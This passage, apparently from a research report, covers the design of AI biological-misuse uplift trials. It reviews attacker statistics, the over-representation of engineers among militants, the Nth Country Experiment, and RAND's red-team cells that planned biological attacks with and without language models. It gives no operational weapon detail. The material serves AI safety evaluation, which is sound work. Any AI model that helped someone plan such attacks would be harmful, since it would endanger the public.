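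Ackerman and colleagues found that 60% of the 163 more certain perpetrators had used a chemical or biological agent, and 81% had at least obtained a weapon. These alarming rates may partly reflect this kind of bias because, as the researchers acknowledge, cases ending in an attack are the most likely to be reported. Many of the attacks may also have been crude, so these rates should not be compared with the 5% to 7% of participants who completed the core sequence in Boston.

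For biological weapons alone, 11 of 44 perpetrators had used an agent. These 44 are not a random sample of all such people, and a larger database would not fix that if its new cases came to light in the same way. Even if the sample were random, the true rate could be between about 15% and 40%.

The public may not learn of an attack even if it succeeds. The Rajneeshees made 751 people ill, and the authorities did not know for a year that the outbreak was deliberate. Aum's failed biological attacks became known only after the police investigated its chemical ones. The record may therefore omit groups that were more disciplined or whose attacks all failed.

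The record also depends on what governments disclose. About 35% of the people in Binder's list operated in the United States, which he attributes mainly to its relatively open courts. China accounts for 24 events in the entire database, 22 of which come from China's own reports on a single group in 1998. Profiles of the average attacker therefore partly reflect which countries publish information about attackers.

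Nearly all of these cases also happened before AI could give much help with laboratory work. If AI begins to give that help, the people who succeed may have different backgrounds from those who succeeded before. Righetti's model of lone actors who try to cause an epidemic gives a sense of how large the change could be. He divides the people who could afford an attempt into about 150,000 with a PhD in laboratory biology, 20 million with a STEM degree and 200 million others. He estimates how many could make a virus and get past the practical obstacles, and would also want to use it as a weapon.

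In one scenario, AI raises the share of STEM graduates who could make a virus from 1% to 11%, and makes people without a PhD twice as likely to try. The last two columns of this table are a rough calculation from his central estimates.

| Group | Could make a virus now | Could do so with AI | Share of successful lone actors now | Share with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhDs in laboratory biology | 20% | 40% | 70% | 18% |
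| STEM graduates | 1% | 11% | 23% | 63% |
| Others | 0.1% | 1% | 8% | 19% |

By these estimates, most lone actors who could make a virus today and would be willing to use it are trained biologists like Ivins, whom the Boston trial would have excluded. With much stronger AI, most would be STEM graduates, and science students would represent them far better. But this scenario assumes a large uplift from AI, and the Boston trial found no clear sign of an effect that large on its core sequence. The estimates of who would try are also largely guesswork, and experts' estimates of the chances of success differ by several orders of magnitude.

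## Are technically trained people overrepresented among terrorists?

The people known to have sought biological and chemical weapons are too few and too poorly documented to show reliably what training attackers tend to have. Researchers have longer lists of terrorists in general, and the best-known finding from those lists is that a surprising number of violent Islamists studied engineering. If attackers often have technical training, a trial that uses science students in their place is easier to defend.

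### A list of 404 militants

For nearly three decades, the link between engineering and violent Islamism rested on anecdote. In *Why are there so many Engineers among Islamic Radicals?*, Gambetta and Hertog (2009) tested it by compiling a list of 404 members of violent Islamist groups in the Muslim world. Of these, 126 came from the terrorism researcher Marc Sageman's work on international jihadists, 81 were members of Hamas, and 75 had been involved in major attacks such as those of 11 September 2001. Most of the rest came from groups in Egypt, South-East Asia and the Palestinian territories. The sample isn't random, because nobody has a complete list of militants to draw from.

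Gambetta and Hertog could establish the education of 284 of these people. Of these, 196 (69%) had at least started higher education, compared with an enrolment rate of about 12% in the Arab world in the 1980s. They also identified what 178 of the 196 had studied. Engineering was the most common subject, with 78 people, followed by Islamic studies with 34, medicine with 14 and science with seven.

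Engineers therefore made up 43.8% of those with a known subject. To work out how many to expect, Gambetta and Hertog looked at what male students were studying in 12 of the militants' home countries, and gave more weight to countries with more people on the list. The expected share was 18.0%. Their finding that engineers were three to four times as common as expected comes from comparing odds:

odds among militants = 43.8 ÷ 56.2 = 0.78

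odds among male students = 18.0 ÷ 82.0 = 0.22

odds ratio = 0.78 ÷ 0.22 = about 3.5

The share of engineers is only 2.4 times what one would expect (43.8 ÷ 18.0), but the odds ratio is still useful because it compares engineers with people who studied other subjects. Someone who had studied engineering was about three and a half times as likely to be on the list as someone who had studied another subject.

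Gambetta and Hertog also compare the militants with all working men, but this comparison is less reliable. Engineers are 19% of the full list, which Gambetta and Hertog describe as nine times the expected share. That is right if 2.1% of working men are engineers, but this figure excludes Singapore, where engineers are unusually common. With Singapore included, 3.5% of working men are engineers, and the share on the list is about 5.5 times what would be expected.

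Missing data could greatly exaggerate the overrepresentation of engineers, but can't fully account for it. Education is unknown for 120 of the 404 people on the list, and the subject is unknown for another 18. Even if all 404 had been to university and only the 78 known engineers had studied engineering, engineers would still be 19.3% of the total, slightly above the expected 18%.

### Where the pattern weakens or disappears

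Saudi Arabia is the clearest exception. Gambetta and Hertog combined their data with another researcher's list of Saudi insurgents and found only two engineers among the 20 Saudis whose subject of study was known. If the true share of engineers were 44%, the chance of finding so few would be about 0.1%. Among the 25 people involved in the 11 September attacks, only one of the 15 Saudis was an engineer, compared with seven of the ten non-Saudis.

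In Western countries, engineers were overrepresented only among the few Islamist extremists who had been to university. Gambetta and Hertog collected the names of 265 Islamist extremists who had attacked Western countries or plotted to do so by the end of 2006. They could confirm that 33 had been to university, and 13 of the 22 with a known subject were engineers. *Engineers of Jihad* (Gambetta and Hertog, 2007), an earlier working paper, reports that science, engineering and medical graduates were strongly overrepresented in Islamist movements in the Muslim world but not in Western extremist groups.

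*Engineers more likely to be violent extremists, book claims* (Times Higher Education, 2016) reports that in a larger sample of 71 Western extremists with a known university background, 45% had studied engineering, compared with 59% of the original 22. It gives a figure of 16.2% for the general Western population, presumably meaning people who went to university.

The share of engineers also varies greatly with a group's politics. Gambetta and Hertog found almost no engineers but many law and humanities students on the violent left in Europe, Japan and Latin America. Left-wing groups in Iran and Turkey, however, had many engineers. On the far right, engineers were present but not clearly overrepresented.

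| Group | Members with known higher education or subject | Engineers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent Islamists in the Muslim world | 178 | 78 | 44% |
| Saudi militants (nine of them also in the row above) | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| Violent Islamists in the West, to 2006 | 22 | 13 | 59% |
| Non-Islamist Palestinian militants | 93 | 10 | 11% |
| German and Austrian far right | 29 | 6 | 21% |
| Anarchists, 19th and 20th centuries | 54 | 6 | 11% |
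| Red Brigades and other Italian far-left groups | 16 | 1 | 6% |
| Red Army Faction, West Germany | 17 | 0 | 0% |

Most of these samples are tiny, and the share of engineers among students varied between countries and periods, so only large differences mean much. Still, the table shows that terrorists in general are not especially likely to be engineers. Engineers are overrepresented among violent Islamists, mainly those with a university education.

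Gambetta and Hertog also found many technical graduates among 585 members of non-violent Islamist groups in eight countries, but fewer had studied engineering (59) than medicine, pharmacology or science (88). Among the violent militants, engineers outnumbered people from those other fields by 78 to 23. Whatever draws engineers towards violence therefore seems to have less effect on doctors and scientists, whose skills are more relevant to biological weapons.

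### Did groups recruit engineers for their skills?

Gambetta and Hertog reject the explanation that engineers are overrepresented mainly because terrorist groups want them to build bombs. They found no evidence that groups chose recruits for their technical skills. They also argue that most attacks use simple technology and that a group needs only a few bomb-makers. The IRA and ETA, which recruited largely from the working class, were destructive without many engineers. In an interview with the political science website Good Authority, Gambetta and Hertog added that only 15% of the engineers whose roles they could identify had made bombs, and that engineers were no more likely than other graduates to do technical work.

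Gambetta and Hertog's article also contains some evidence for the skills explanation. Three of the four pilots on 11 September were engineers. The article cites a British intelligence dossier reporting that extremist recruiters on campuses were targeting people with technical qualifications, particularly in engineering and IT. Gambetta and Hertog suggest the recruiters were looking for certain personality traits, but recruiters looking for skills would have targeted the same students.

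Islamic State records show that the group took an interest in recruits' skills, at least once they had joined. Dodwell, Milton and Rassler (2016), in *The Caliphate's Global Workforce*, analysed entry forms for 4,173 recruits, most of whom arrived in 2013 and 2014. One was a 28-year-old with a master's degree in chemical engineering, and an official had noted on his form that his experience in chemistry was important. Dodwell and colleagues could not tell whether the group had recruited anyone for their academic background. They link the note-taking to a 2008 internal document in which the group's predecessor complained that its commanders were wasting recruits' talents.

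Gambetta and Hertog's case against the skills explanation is convincing for guns and bombs but much weaker for biological weapons, which require skills that few recruits have. A group that wanted such weapons would have good reason to look for scientists, as Aum Shinrikyo did, so what ordinary militants studied is a poor guide to who would work in its laboratory.

### Friends, careers and personality

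Engineers could also cluster in a group because its founders happened to be engineering students and tended to recruit friends from their faculty. Gambetta and Hertog accept that this probably affected the number of engineers in each group. But the militants on their list came from at least four networks that grew up separately, among North Africans, South-East Asians, Palestinians and international Arab jihadists, and engineers were common in all of them. Engineers are unlikely to have founded all of these networks by chance.

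Gambetta and Hertog think frustrated careers are part of the answer. Engineering is among the most prestigious and selective subjects in much of the Muslim world, and its graduates expected good jobs that often did not exist once economies faltered in the 1970s and 1980s. Saudi Arabia fits this account well. Its engineers had little trouble finding work, and Gambetta and Hertog told Good Authority that the largest group among its educated radicals is graduates in Islamic studies, who have poor job prospects there.

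Evidence from the Islamic State also suggests that unemployment plays a part in recruitment. In *Unemployment and Violent Extremism*, Abdel Jelil, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) matched nearly 3,000 foreign recruits to the unemployment rate among people in their country with the same level of education. Groups with higher unemployment had more recruits, at least in countries fairly close to Syria. Because the researchers compared education levels within each country, differences between countries, such as religion or politics, cannot easily explain the result. But they did not look at what recruits had studied, so their data can't show whether unemployment affects engineers more than other graduates.

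Poor job prospects cannot explain why engineers were also common among educated extremists in the West, where engineers generally find good jobs. Gambetta and Hertog therefore add a second cause, a way of thinking that they believe is more common among engineers. In a 1984 survey of American academics, 46% of the male engineers were both religious and conservative, compared with 35% in economics and business, 22% in the sciences and 11% in the social sciences. First- and second-year students showed a similar ranking, which suggests that engineering attracts such people rather than making them that way. In their later book, *Engineers of jihad* (Gambetta and Hertog, 2016), they link engineers to a mindset that seeks order and hierarchy, and argue that Islamist and far-right ideologies appeal to people who have it.

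The evidence for this mindset is indirect, since none of it comes from testing militants, and it is weaker outside the United States. In a 1998 survey of 16 mostly Western countries, engineers were no more religious than other graduates and not significantly further to the right, although 13.9% of them were both religious and right-wing, compared with an expected 9.4%. Economists came close to engineers in the American survey, but only 12 of the 178 militants had studied business or economics. If the mindset was enough to radicalise engineers with good careers in the West, it should also have radicalised some in Saudi Arabia, where few militants were engineers. Frustrated graduates in Islamic studies may have filled the Saudi groups, though, and so reduced the engineers' share.

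Fazeli's review of *Engineers of Jihad* objects to both halves of the explanation. On careers, the book treats the low number of graduates among Western extremists as a sign that people with good prospects stay away from violence. But Muslims in the West have less education on average than their neighbours, and the book acknowledges that the extremists are roughly as educated as the Muslim communities they come from. Graduates are therefore not underrepresented relative to those communities, and career prospects are not needed to explain their low number.

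Fazeli argues that students in the Middle East often choose engineering because of class, gender or family pressure rather than temperament. This is a serious objection to inferring personality from a degree, but the count of engineers is the same whatever their reasons for choosing the subject.

### Who gets onto the list

*Engineering Jihad?* (ASIS, 2009) describes a discussion in which Sageman raised a different problem. He argued that Gambetta and Hertog had considered only groups relevant to the West and had left out Algerian and Moroccan groups, in which engineers were not overrepresented. The Algerian movement was probably the largest of all, and by his count it had killed more than 100,000 people in ten years. If the sample included Algerians in proportion to their numbers, the share of engineers could be much lower.

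Sageman also said that people arrested after 2003 were very different from those arrested earlier. According to a Carnegie Endowment summary of the discussion, he explained that waves of terrorism start at universities and that the share of educated members falls as organisations mature. Hertog replied that later militants were less likely to have degrees, but that those who had them still tended to be engineers. Both can be right, because engineers can remain common among graduates while becoming rare in the group as a whole.

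Prominent members are also better recorded than ordinary ones. Gambetta and Hertog acknowledge that this could exaggerate how educated militants are, but see no reason why it should favour one subject over another. However, they also note that many engineers in Hamas held senior management positions. If engineers rise to the top more often than other graduates, a list of well-known members will overstate the proportion of engineers.

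This bias could account for the whole result only if it were very strong, making engineers about three and a half times as likely as other graduate members to appear on the list. If it made them one and a half times as likely, the odds ratio would fall from 3.5 to about 2.4. Gambetta and Hertog's basic finding is therefore probably right for the groups they studied, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

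### Terrorists' education more generally

The finding about engineers belongs to a longer debate over whether poverty and poor schooling cause terrorism. Krueger and Maleckova (2002), in *Education, Poverty, Political Violence and Terrorism*, found that people with secondary or higher education, or with a living standard above the poverty line, were more likely to take part in the Lebanese group Hezbollah. They also found that most Israeli settlers who attacked Palestinians in the early 1980s had well-paid occupations. In NBER's *Poverty and Low Education Don't Cause Terrorism*, they describe any link between terrorism and poverty or education as "indirect, complicated, and probably quite weak". Gambetta and Hertog cite the economist Claude Berrebi's 2003 work, among other studies, as further evidence that militants tend to be more educated than the people around them.

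The Islamic State's recruits fit this pattern, though their education was modest in absolute terms. Abdel Jelil and colleagues found that in most countries, recruits were more likely than the average worker to have secondary or higher education. But Dodwell and colleagues found that only 30% of those who stated their education had been to college, and only 36 had done graduate work or earned an advanced degree. Unskilled labour was the most common occupation, at 20%, and 17% were students. Nobody has published a count of the engineers among them that could test Gambetta and Hertog's finding directly.

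Among the 1,050 recruits whose preferred role Abdel Jelil and colleagues could identify, those with higher education were also far more likely than those with only primary schooling to ask for administrative work rather than fighting. So a recruit with a technical degree won't necessarily do technical work, whereas every participant in a laboratory trial must.

American extremists are not especially uneducated either. START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland, reports that most people in its database of US extremists come from middle-class backgrounds and have at least some college education. That is also true of most American adults, so it does not show that educated people are overrepresented. Education levels also vary with ideology. An article in Generations, a journal on ageing, reports that nearly half of far-right offenders in the United States had never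 been to college, and that their average age was nearly 38.

### Most engineers are not terrorists

Even a large overrepresentation reveals almost nothing about any particular engineer. Suppose that a country has a million male graduates, and that 100 of them join a violent group. That number is invented and probably far too high for most countries. If 18% of the graduates are engineers, and 44% of those who join are, the numbers are:

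| Graduates | Number | Join a violent group | Rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 180,000 | 44 | 24 |
| Others | 820,000 | 56 | 7 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 100 | 10 |

An engineer is about three and a half times as likely as another graduate to become a militant, but 99.98% of engineers never do. If police suspected every engineer, they would be wrong about 4,000 times for each time they were right, and would still miss more than half of the militants.

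The general formula is:

chance that an engineer is a militant = chance that a graduate is a militant × (engineers' share of militants ÷ engineers' share of graduates)

In the example, that is 0.01% × (44 ÷ 18), or 0.024%. The starting chance is so small that multiplying it by 2.4 makes little practical difference.

Recruiting engineers for an uplift study would therefore not amount to recruiting would-be attackers. But researchers can use the data to estimate the mix of training among militants, which they need to reweight a study's results.

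### What this means for samples of science students

Of the 404 militants on Gambetta and Hertog's list, 101 (25%) are known to have studied engineering, medicine or science. If everyone whose education or subject is unknown had also studied one of these, the share would be 59%. In the Boston trial, 82% of participants came from STEM fields, which is higher than either figure. A random sample of the public in the militants' home countries would have too few technically trained people, since only about 12% of young people there went to university at all. It is hard to tell which sample would be closer to the militants.

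The range still narrows the estimate. In the earlier invented example, the risk ratio could be anywhere from 1.5 to 3 when the share of STEM-trained attackers was unknown. If attackers had the same mix of training as this list, the ratio would be between about 1.7 and 2.1, and the gain between 4.3 and 4.6 percentage points. The technical share of the Islamic State's recruits must be below 30%, because only 30% had been to college. If it were 15%, the ratio would be about 2.3.

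However, this calculation treats all technical training as equivalent, including engineering and laboratory biology. An engineer may be good at following procedures and finding faults, but a civil engineer has probably never kept a cell line alive. Half of the Boston trial's participants came from biological fields, while only seven of the 178 militants with a known subject had studied science of any kind. In this respect, the participants resemble typical violent Islamists less than the label "STEM" suggests.

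Such a sample might still resemble the far fewer people who would attempt a biological attack, since people with biological training are more likely to consider one. But Gambetta and Hertog's data cannot show this, because nearly everyone on their list belonged to a group that relied on guns and bombs. Medicine is the most common field among people known to have sought chemical or biological weapons, which is another reason not to base a sample on the number of engineers.

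Matching participants to militants by degree also leaves out whatever separates the few engineers who join violent groups from the many who don't. Gambetta and Hertog deliberately did not try to explain that difference. If they are right about the mindset, the difference may include a strong need for certainty, and someone with that need might accept a chatbot's first answer without checking it. They could gain less from AI than an ordinary engineering student when the answer is wrong, and more when it is right and the student wastes time doubting it.

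## Can participants be made to resemble attackers more closely?

Researchers who want participants with more of an attacker's skills can hire specialists instead of advertising for students. An American weapons laboratory did this with physicists in the 1960s, and others have since done it with professional hackers and with teams of policy researchers.

### Physicists standing in for a nuclear state

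In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, began the Nth Country Experiment. Officials were worried about how many more countries would get the bomb. According to the Nuclear Museum, the laboratory wanted to know whether a few capable physicists with no background in nuclear weapons could produce a credible design from unclassified sources.

The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified government documents, describes how the experiment worked. It began with David Dobson and David Pipkorn, physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, and Robert Selden joined them a year later. The project was meant to last one year but took three. The physicists and the committee overseeing them could communicate only in writing, so that nobody could give away an answer through a facial expression. The physicists produced a design on paper,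 and the laboratory concluded that a government with limited resources could do the same.

*No Experience Necessary* (Stober, 2003), a magazine article about the experiment, was introduced with the line "three post-docs with no nuclear knowledge could design a working atom bomb". This makes the participants sound more ordinary than they were. At a briefing, someone asked whether any three physicists could have succeeded. James Frank, a veteran weapons designer who edited the laboratory's report, suggested not, because these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. Participants of that calibre are reasonable for modelling a government, which can pick from all its physicists, but less suitable for modelling a terrorist group.

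It is also unclear how good the design was. The historian Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, notes that the government has blacked out most of the evaluation, and that the surviving lines describe the physicists as too confident. He found no evidence of success beyond Dobson's memory of an encouraging remark by Frank. A briefing declassified since then describes the experiment as a success, but the technical details remain secret. Even a perfect design would have left most of the work undone. The laboratory's report estimated that making the material would take several hundred staff and a plant costing about $60 million.

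The physicists chose the harder of two approaches, partly because they found it more interesting. The official reviewers thought this choice was logical for a scientist, but that a real government might care more about quick results. The laboratory had recruited people with roughly the right skills, but they still made decisions according to their own aims. The reviewers' criticism also applies to uplift studies, where biologists might prefer an elegant method to a crude one that would satisfy an attacker.

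Wellerstein adds that the experiment is a poor guide to terrorism because the task was to design a weapon powerful enough to matter militarily, and a terrorist could settle for much less. At best, the experiment shows that three excellent physicists could do the task. It also had no comparison group, so it can't show how much any particular source of information helped them.

### Professional hackers

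In network security, professional red teamers legally attack computer systems with the owners' permission, and the Tularosa study recruited them as participants. *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021) describes how they spent two days attacking copies of a simulated network that were identical except that some contained decoys. The researchers also told some participants that there might be deception. The four resulting groups had decoys and a warning, only decoys, only a warning, or neither.

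Deception made it harder for the hackers to reach real targets, and those who believed in it were more likely to express confusion and self-doubt. Professionals are useful in this kind of study because decoys might disrupt their habits and their expectations of what a real network looks like, while a beginner might never notice anything wrong.

The study also suggests a way to recreate part of an attacker's situation in a trial. Researchers cannot recruit people who fear discovery, but they can randomly vary what participants believe about their surroundings. In an uplift study, they could tell half of the AI group that someone will review their questions for signs of misuse, and see whether those participants ask fewer questions and do worse than the other half.

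Red teamers still risk nothing, and because they attack networks for a living, they have more experience than a first-time attacker would. Biology has no equivalent profession to recruit from.

### RAND's planning teams

RAND's red-team study combined several kinds of specialist. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes 15 teams, or "cells", most or all with three members, who played malicious actors and wrote plans for a biological attack. Each cell worked on one of four scenarios, which specified the attackers' aims and resources. The attackers ranged from a doomsday cult to a private military company.

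The main experiment had twelve "red" cells. RAND suggested that each include a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone with experience with language models. In every scenario, one cell had only the internet, while two others each also had one of two language models from the summer of 2023. The cells had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per person. Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans for feasibility on a nine-point scale, and RAND combined the two sets of scores into a measure of viability.

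RAND added three cells to one scenario to see how much participants' backgrounds mattered. Two "crimson" cells had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. A "black" cell knew language models very well but lacked experience in biology and operations.

| Cells | Information available | Average viability score (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Four red cells | Internet only | 3.52 |
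| Four red cells | Internet and model A | 3.64 |
| Four red cells | Internet and model B | 2.96 |
| One crimson cell | Internet and model A | 2.12 |
| One crimson cell | Internet and model B | 1.25 |
| One black cell | Internet and model B | 5.24 |

The red cells with a language model scored 0.22 points lower on average than those without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). Individual red cells' scores ranged from 1.98 to 5.11. Mouton and colleagues concluded that team composition seemed to cause more of the variation than access to AI did. Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, agreed that team composition probably matters more.

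This is plausible, but it depends heavily on three extra cells. In the scenario they worked on, the cells using model B scored 1.25, 3.24 and 5.24, a very large spread. With model A, the crimson cell scored only 0.25 points below the red cell. The black cell started late. Only four experts scored its plan, and they did so without the formal discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Subtracting half a point would leave the black cell at 4.74, still well above the other cells in its scenario but no longer the highest of the 15.

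RAND chose the black cell's members for their skill with language models, but Mouton and colleagues attribute the cell's biology score mainly to diligent reading of published research. RAND could have checked this explanation by testing every participant's ability to read scientific papers beforehand.

A team's background can also change its score without changing how much AI helps it. No crimson or black cell worked with the internet alone, so we can't tell whether either type gained more from AI than the red cells did. The study is much better evidence that background affects baseline performance than that it affects how much a team gains from AI.

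Role-play did not always give participants an attacker's intent. One internet-only red cell spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of its scenario, which a real attacker would not do. It scored lowest of the four internet-only cells, and the other three averaged 3.70. Mouton and colleagues also acknowledge that participants may have lacked the knowledge to imitate real attackers.

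### Writing the threat model first

Researchers can make participants more like attackers without hiring elite specialists. The easiest step is to write the threat model before recruiting anyone. It might describe a biology graduate aged 25 to 45 who has worked in a laboratory for a year, has modest savings and can work alone in the evenings for a year. Recruiters can look for most of these traits, and the description also shows what they cannot recruit for.

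If researchers write the threat model after recruiting, they may be tempted to fit it to the participants they have. People can also apply a study's result to a question that its participants were never meant to answer, as happened when the Nth Country Experiment was applied to terrorism.

The document is easy to write, but following it can be expensive. A trial that represents four kinds of attacker needs enough people of each kind, so it may need four times as many participants. RAND's study had four scenarios but only one red cell for each combination of scenario and information source. If a cell did badly, the cause could have been its members, its scenario or its language model.

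### Quotas by background

A quota reserves places for particular kinds of people. A trial with 150 places might reserve 50 for laboratory technicians, 50 for science graduates with little practical experience and 50 for people with no scientific training. Researchers could then estimate the effect of AI for each group and reweight the results. They can't do this for a group that is missing from the trial.

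Age and occupation are good candidates for quotas. The people known to have sought chemical or biological weapons were 38 on average, and only 10% of lone-actor terrorists in one large sample were students. A laboratory trial could admit more people like them by running in the evenings and at weekends, but it would need staff at those times and would probably take more weeks to reach the same number of hours.

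Experienced people are also expensive. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues studied AI in legal work with law students because practising lawyers cost too much. Walsh reports that OpenAI paid its experts $100 an hour. Paying participants at that rate in a trial as large and long as Active Site's in Boston would cost about $2.4 million (153 people × 156 hours × $100).

Degrees and job titles are imperfect guides to skill, so researchers can test applicants as well. *Decoys in Cybersecurity* (2021) describes a study that, unlike Tularosa, recruited through university email lists, social media, cybersecurity groups and Mechanical Turk. Applicants had to correctly answer seven out of ten questions about network security. Of the 95 who took the test, 71 passed and 48 took part. Their average age was 33, much closer to that of known attackers than Boston's 23 or 24.

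The test was an easy way to exclude people without basic knowledge, though the researchers needed about two applicants for every participant. Those who passed were probably still not equivalent to professionals, since answering questions about attacks is easier than carrying one out. They also worked for only an hour, compared with two days in the Tularosa study.

Quotas match participants to attackers only on the traits that researchers choose. Technicians who volunteer for a study may still be more cooperative than other technicians. Quotas also divide the sample. With 50 people of each type, each arm has only 25 of that type, and at Boston's completion rates one or two of those 25 would finish the core sequence. For trials with fewer than 500 people, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends randomising separately within each type, which keeps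 the two arms balanced but cannot make up for having so few people.

### People with some training, or novices?

Researchers with a limited budget may have to choose between novices and people with some biological training. The case for trained people is that they start closer to success and can ask a chatbot better questions. They also fit Anthropic's lower threshold and more closely resemble the people who did the technical work in the best-documented attempts.

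The reply is that novices are far more numerous, so even a small improvement in their chances could produce many capable people. Righetti's scenario with much stronger AI gives a sense of the numbers, although they are largely guesswork. Multiplying the number of STEM graduates, and of people with no scientific degree, by the rise in the share of each who could make a virus gives:

additional capable STEM graduates = 20 million × 10 percentage points = 2 million

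additional capable others = 200 million × 0.9 percentage points = 1.8 million

The much larger population almost makes up for the much smaller gain. Although these people could make a virus, hardly any of them would want to. Under Righetti's assumptions about other obstacles and about who would try, a company that tested only STEM graduates would miss the roughly one-fifth of the danger in this scenario that comes from people with no scientific degree.

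Trained participants also make a trial more informative, because more of them succeed. Suppose AI doubles everyone's chance of success. A trial would need about 2,300 people in each arm to detect this reliably if novices succeed 1% of the time without AI, but only about 200 if trained people succeed 10% of the time. These rates are invented, but low completion rates were a serious problem in Boston.

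For difficult laboratory tasks, it therefore makes sense to recruit mostly people with some training. Researchers could give novices easier tasks, or measure their progress through the steps of a hard one. They should not assume that AI multiplies both groups' chances of success by the same amount, because that is one of the main things such a trial could test.

### Longer trials and larger bonuses

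A longer trial gives persistent people more time to learn from failure, but it is expensive. Four more weeks on Boston's timetable would mean about 12,000 more paid hours if everyone stayed. Paskov and colleagues add that the AI system is more likely to change during a longer study, and companies may update it without telling the researchers.

Researchers could instead offer everyone an optional extra month. This would cost less, and the number of people who accepted would be evidence about persistence. Researchers would still need to compare everyone who was originally randomly assigned, because the people who choose to continue with AI may differ from those who choose to continue without it.

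Tying pay to success can be cheap when the task is hard. Only nine people completed Boston's core sequence, so a bonus of $10,000 each would have cost $90,000 if the number of finishers had stayed the same. Even in the hour-long decoy study, almost half of a person's pay could depend on performance, since the base payment was $12 and the bonus was up to $10.

A large bonus may have little effect on participants whose hours are fixed, and it gives the comparison group a reason to use AI secretly. Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that they monitor computers to detect this. Some suggested an "amnesty" after the study, letting participants admit breaking the rules without penalty so that researchers can exclude their data. Both measures would make sense in a trial with large bonuses, but excluding people who confess could make the two groups less comparable, especially if more determined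 participants are more likely to cheat.

### Recording persistence and other traits

Researchers can at least measure most of the traits they would like to match. Before the trial, they could give participants a tedious puzzle and record how long each person keeps trying, ask about previous long projects, or test how well people follow a scientific paper. If the most persistent volunteers gained much more from AI than the others, the average for the whole sample would probably understate the gain for determined attackers.

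The best time to measure traits is before random assignment. Under the guidelines for AI trials, researchers should at this stage record motivation, experience with AI and performance on a preliminary task. Researchers in the Boston trial tested nonverbal reasoning only at the end, after some people had left. A persistence test at the end would be even less useful, since eight weeks of failure might have changed how long people were willing to try.

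These tests are cheap and take perhaps an hour per participant. Their main weakness is that a trial with 150 people can detect only very large differences between persistent and impatient participants. Researchers could pool data from several trials that used the same tests, which would be a good reason to agree on a standard set.

### Reporting the best performers

An organisation that wants a weapon needs only a few capable people, so the average volunteer's results may be the wrong ones to focus on. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks AI companies to report representative scores when they test a model on its own, and suggests that the mean and the maximum will usually be the most informative. It argues that a single dangerous answer may matter more than typical performance. The same argument applies to participants in uplift studies.

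Maximum scores can mislead, though, because they depend on the size of the group. In RAND's study, eight red cells had a language model and four did not, so even if AI made no difference, there would be a two-in-three chance that the best of the 12 cells had AI. The best cell with a language model scored 5.11 and the best without one scored 4.32, although the average was lower with AI. Given the unequal group sizes, this 0.79-point gap may not mean that AI helped the most capable attackers.

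A fairer comparison uses the best score among four of the eight AI cells, averaged over all 70 ways of choosing four. That average is about 4.47, which reduces the gain from 0.79 to 0.15. With so few cells, even this smaller gain could easily be due to chance.

In a larger trial, researchers could compare the top tenth of each group, if they plan to in advance. This costs nothing extra, but the top tenth of a 77-person group is about eight people, so the estimate will be noisy. It also won't represent experts if the study excluded them.

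### What the current guidance recommends

Much of the practical advice comes from interviews in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, a working paper by Paskov and colleagues that RAND published in March 2026. They contacted 53 people with experience of uplift studies and interviewed 16, only one of whom worked at an AI company. The interviewees discussed 16 studies, seven of which concerned misuse by attackers. The 16 studies had a median of 110 participants and recruited mainly through partner organisations, social media and direct approaches.

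One practitioner distinguished between how well people use AI now and how well they will use it in a few years, after much more practice. Researchers should choose different participants to study each. People who are already expert at using chatbots may represent today's attackers poorly but be more like the attackers of a few years from now. The distinction matters especially for open-weight models, because a company cannot withdraw one after people have learned to use it well.

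The interviews produced few answers to the problem of recruiting attackers. Three of the solutions Paskov and colleagues propose are meant to help with recruitment in general. The first is to study the gradual release of new AI products, so that real users serve as participants. This could work well for studying lawyers or programmers, but attackers would be too rare among the users to find and would not identify themselves. The second is to simulate some participants with AI, which they recommend only as a supplement to studying people. The third is statistical adjustment such as reweighting, which can't make up for participants' lack of malicious intent.

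A more promising suggestion is to ask outside experts and decision-makers, before the study begins, how well its task represents the real one and what each possible result would imply. Researchers could ask the same about the participants. If a company agreed beforehand that failure by students would not reassure it about trained biologists, it would find it harder to claim otherwise afterwards.

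STREAM was written mainly for tests of AI models without human participants, but an appendix gives provisional advice on uplift studies. It advises researchers to report which traits they sought in participants, how they defined a "novice" and how a convenience sample may have affected the result. It also warns against relying on a company's own employees, who may be more technically skilled than many attackers. Employees who know each other may also help each other when the study is meant to measure individual performance. People with security clearances may know far more about the subject than most attackers.

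The 33 guidelines for AI trials are more demanding. Researchers should define the people a study represents by their expertise and their experience with AI, explain why they chose them, and report how closely the sample matches. For attackers, researchers can only partly report this match, because they could compare participants' age and education with the incomplete records of past cases, but not their persistence or skill.

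The guidelines also set a stricter standard of evidence for new claims about AI's effects, a p-value below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. Meeting it requires about 70% more participants for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. A trial with two equal groups would need roughly 330 to 590 people to detect effects of the size the guidelines suggest planning for (0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations). That is at least three times the median size of the studies in the interviews.

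This is a reasonable standard for claiming that AI helps people, but a poor one for concluding that it doesn't, because a company worried about catastrophic misuse may want to act on much weaker evidence of uplift. The guidelines do describe p-values as a continuous measure of evidence rather than a pass-or-fail test. They are also new, and their developers acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that following them improves research.

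### Rewriting RAND's headline

The guidelines include a template for stating a result without exaggerating it. The statement should include the participants, their task and AI access, the estimated effect with its confidence interval, the outcome, the comparison and the length of the study. It should end with a note on which wider claims need more evidence.

RAND's study is a good candidate. Walsh reports that RAND concluded that chatbots do not make a biological attack by people outside governments any more likely, and objects that the study tested only planning. RAND's published scores for the 12 red cells are enough to calculate a 95% confidence interval for the difference, so the conclusion can be rewritten as follows:

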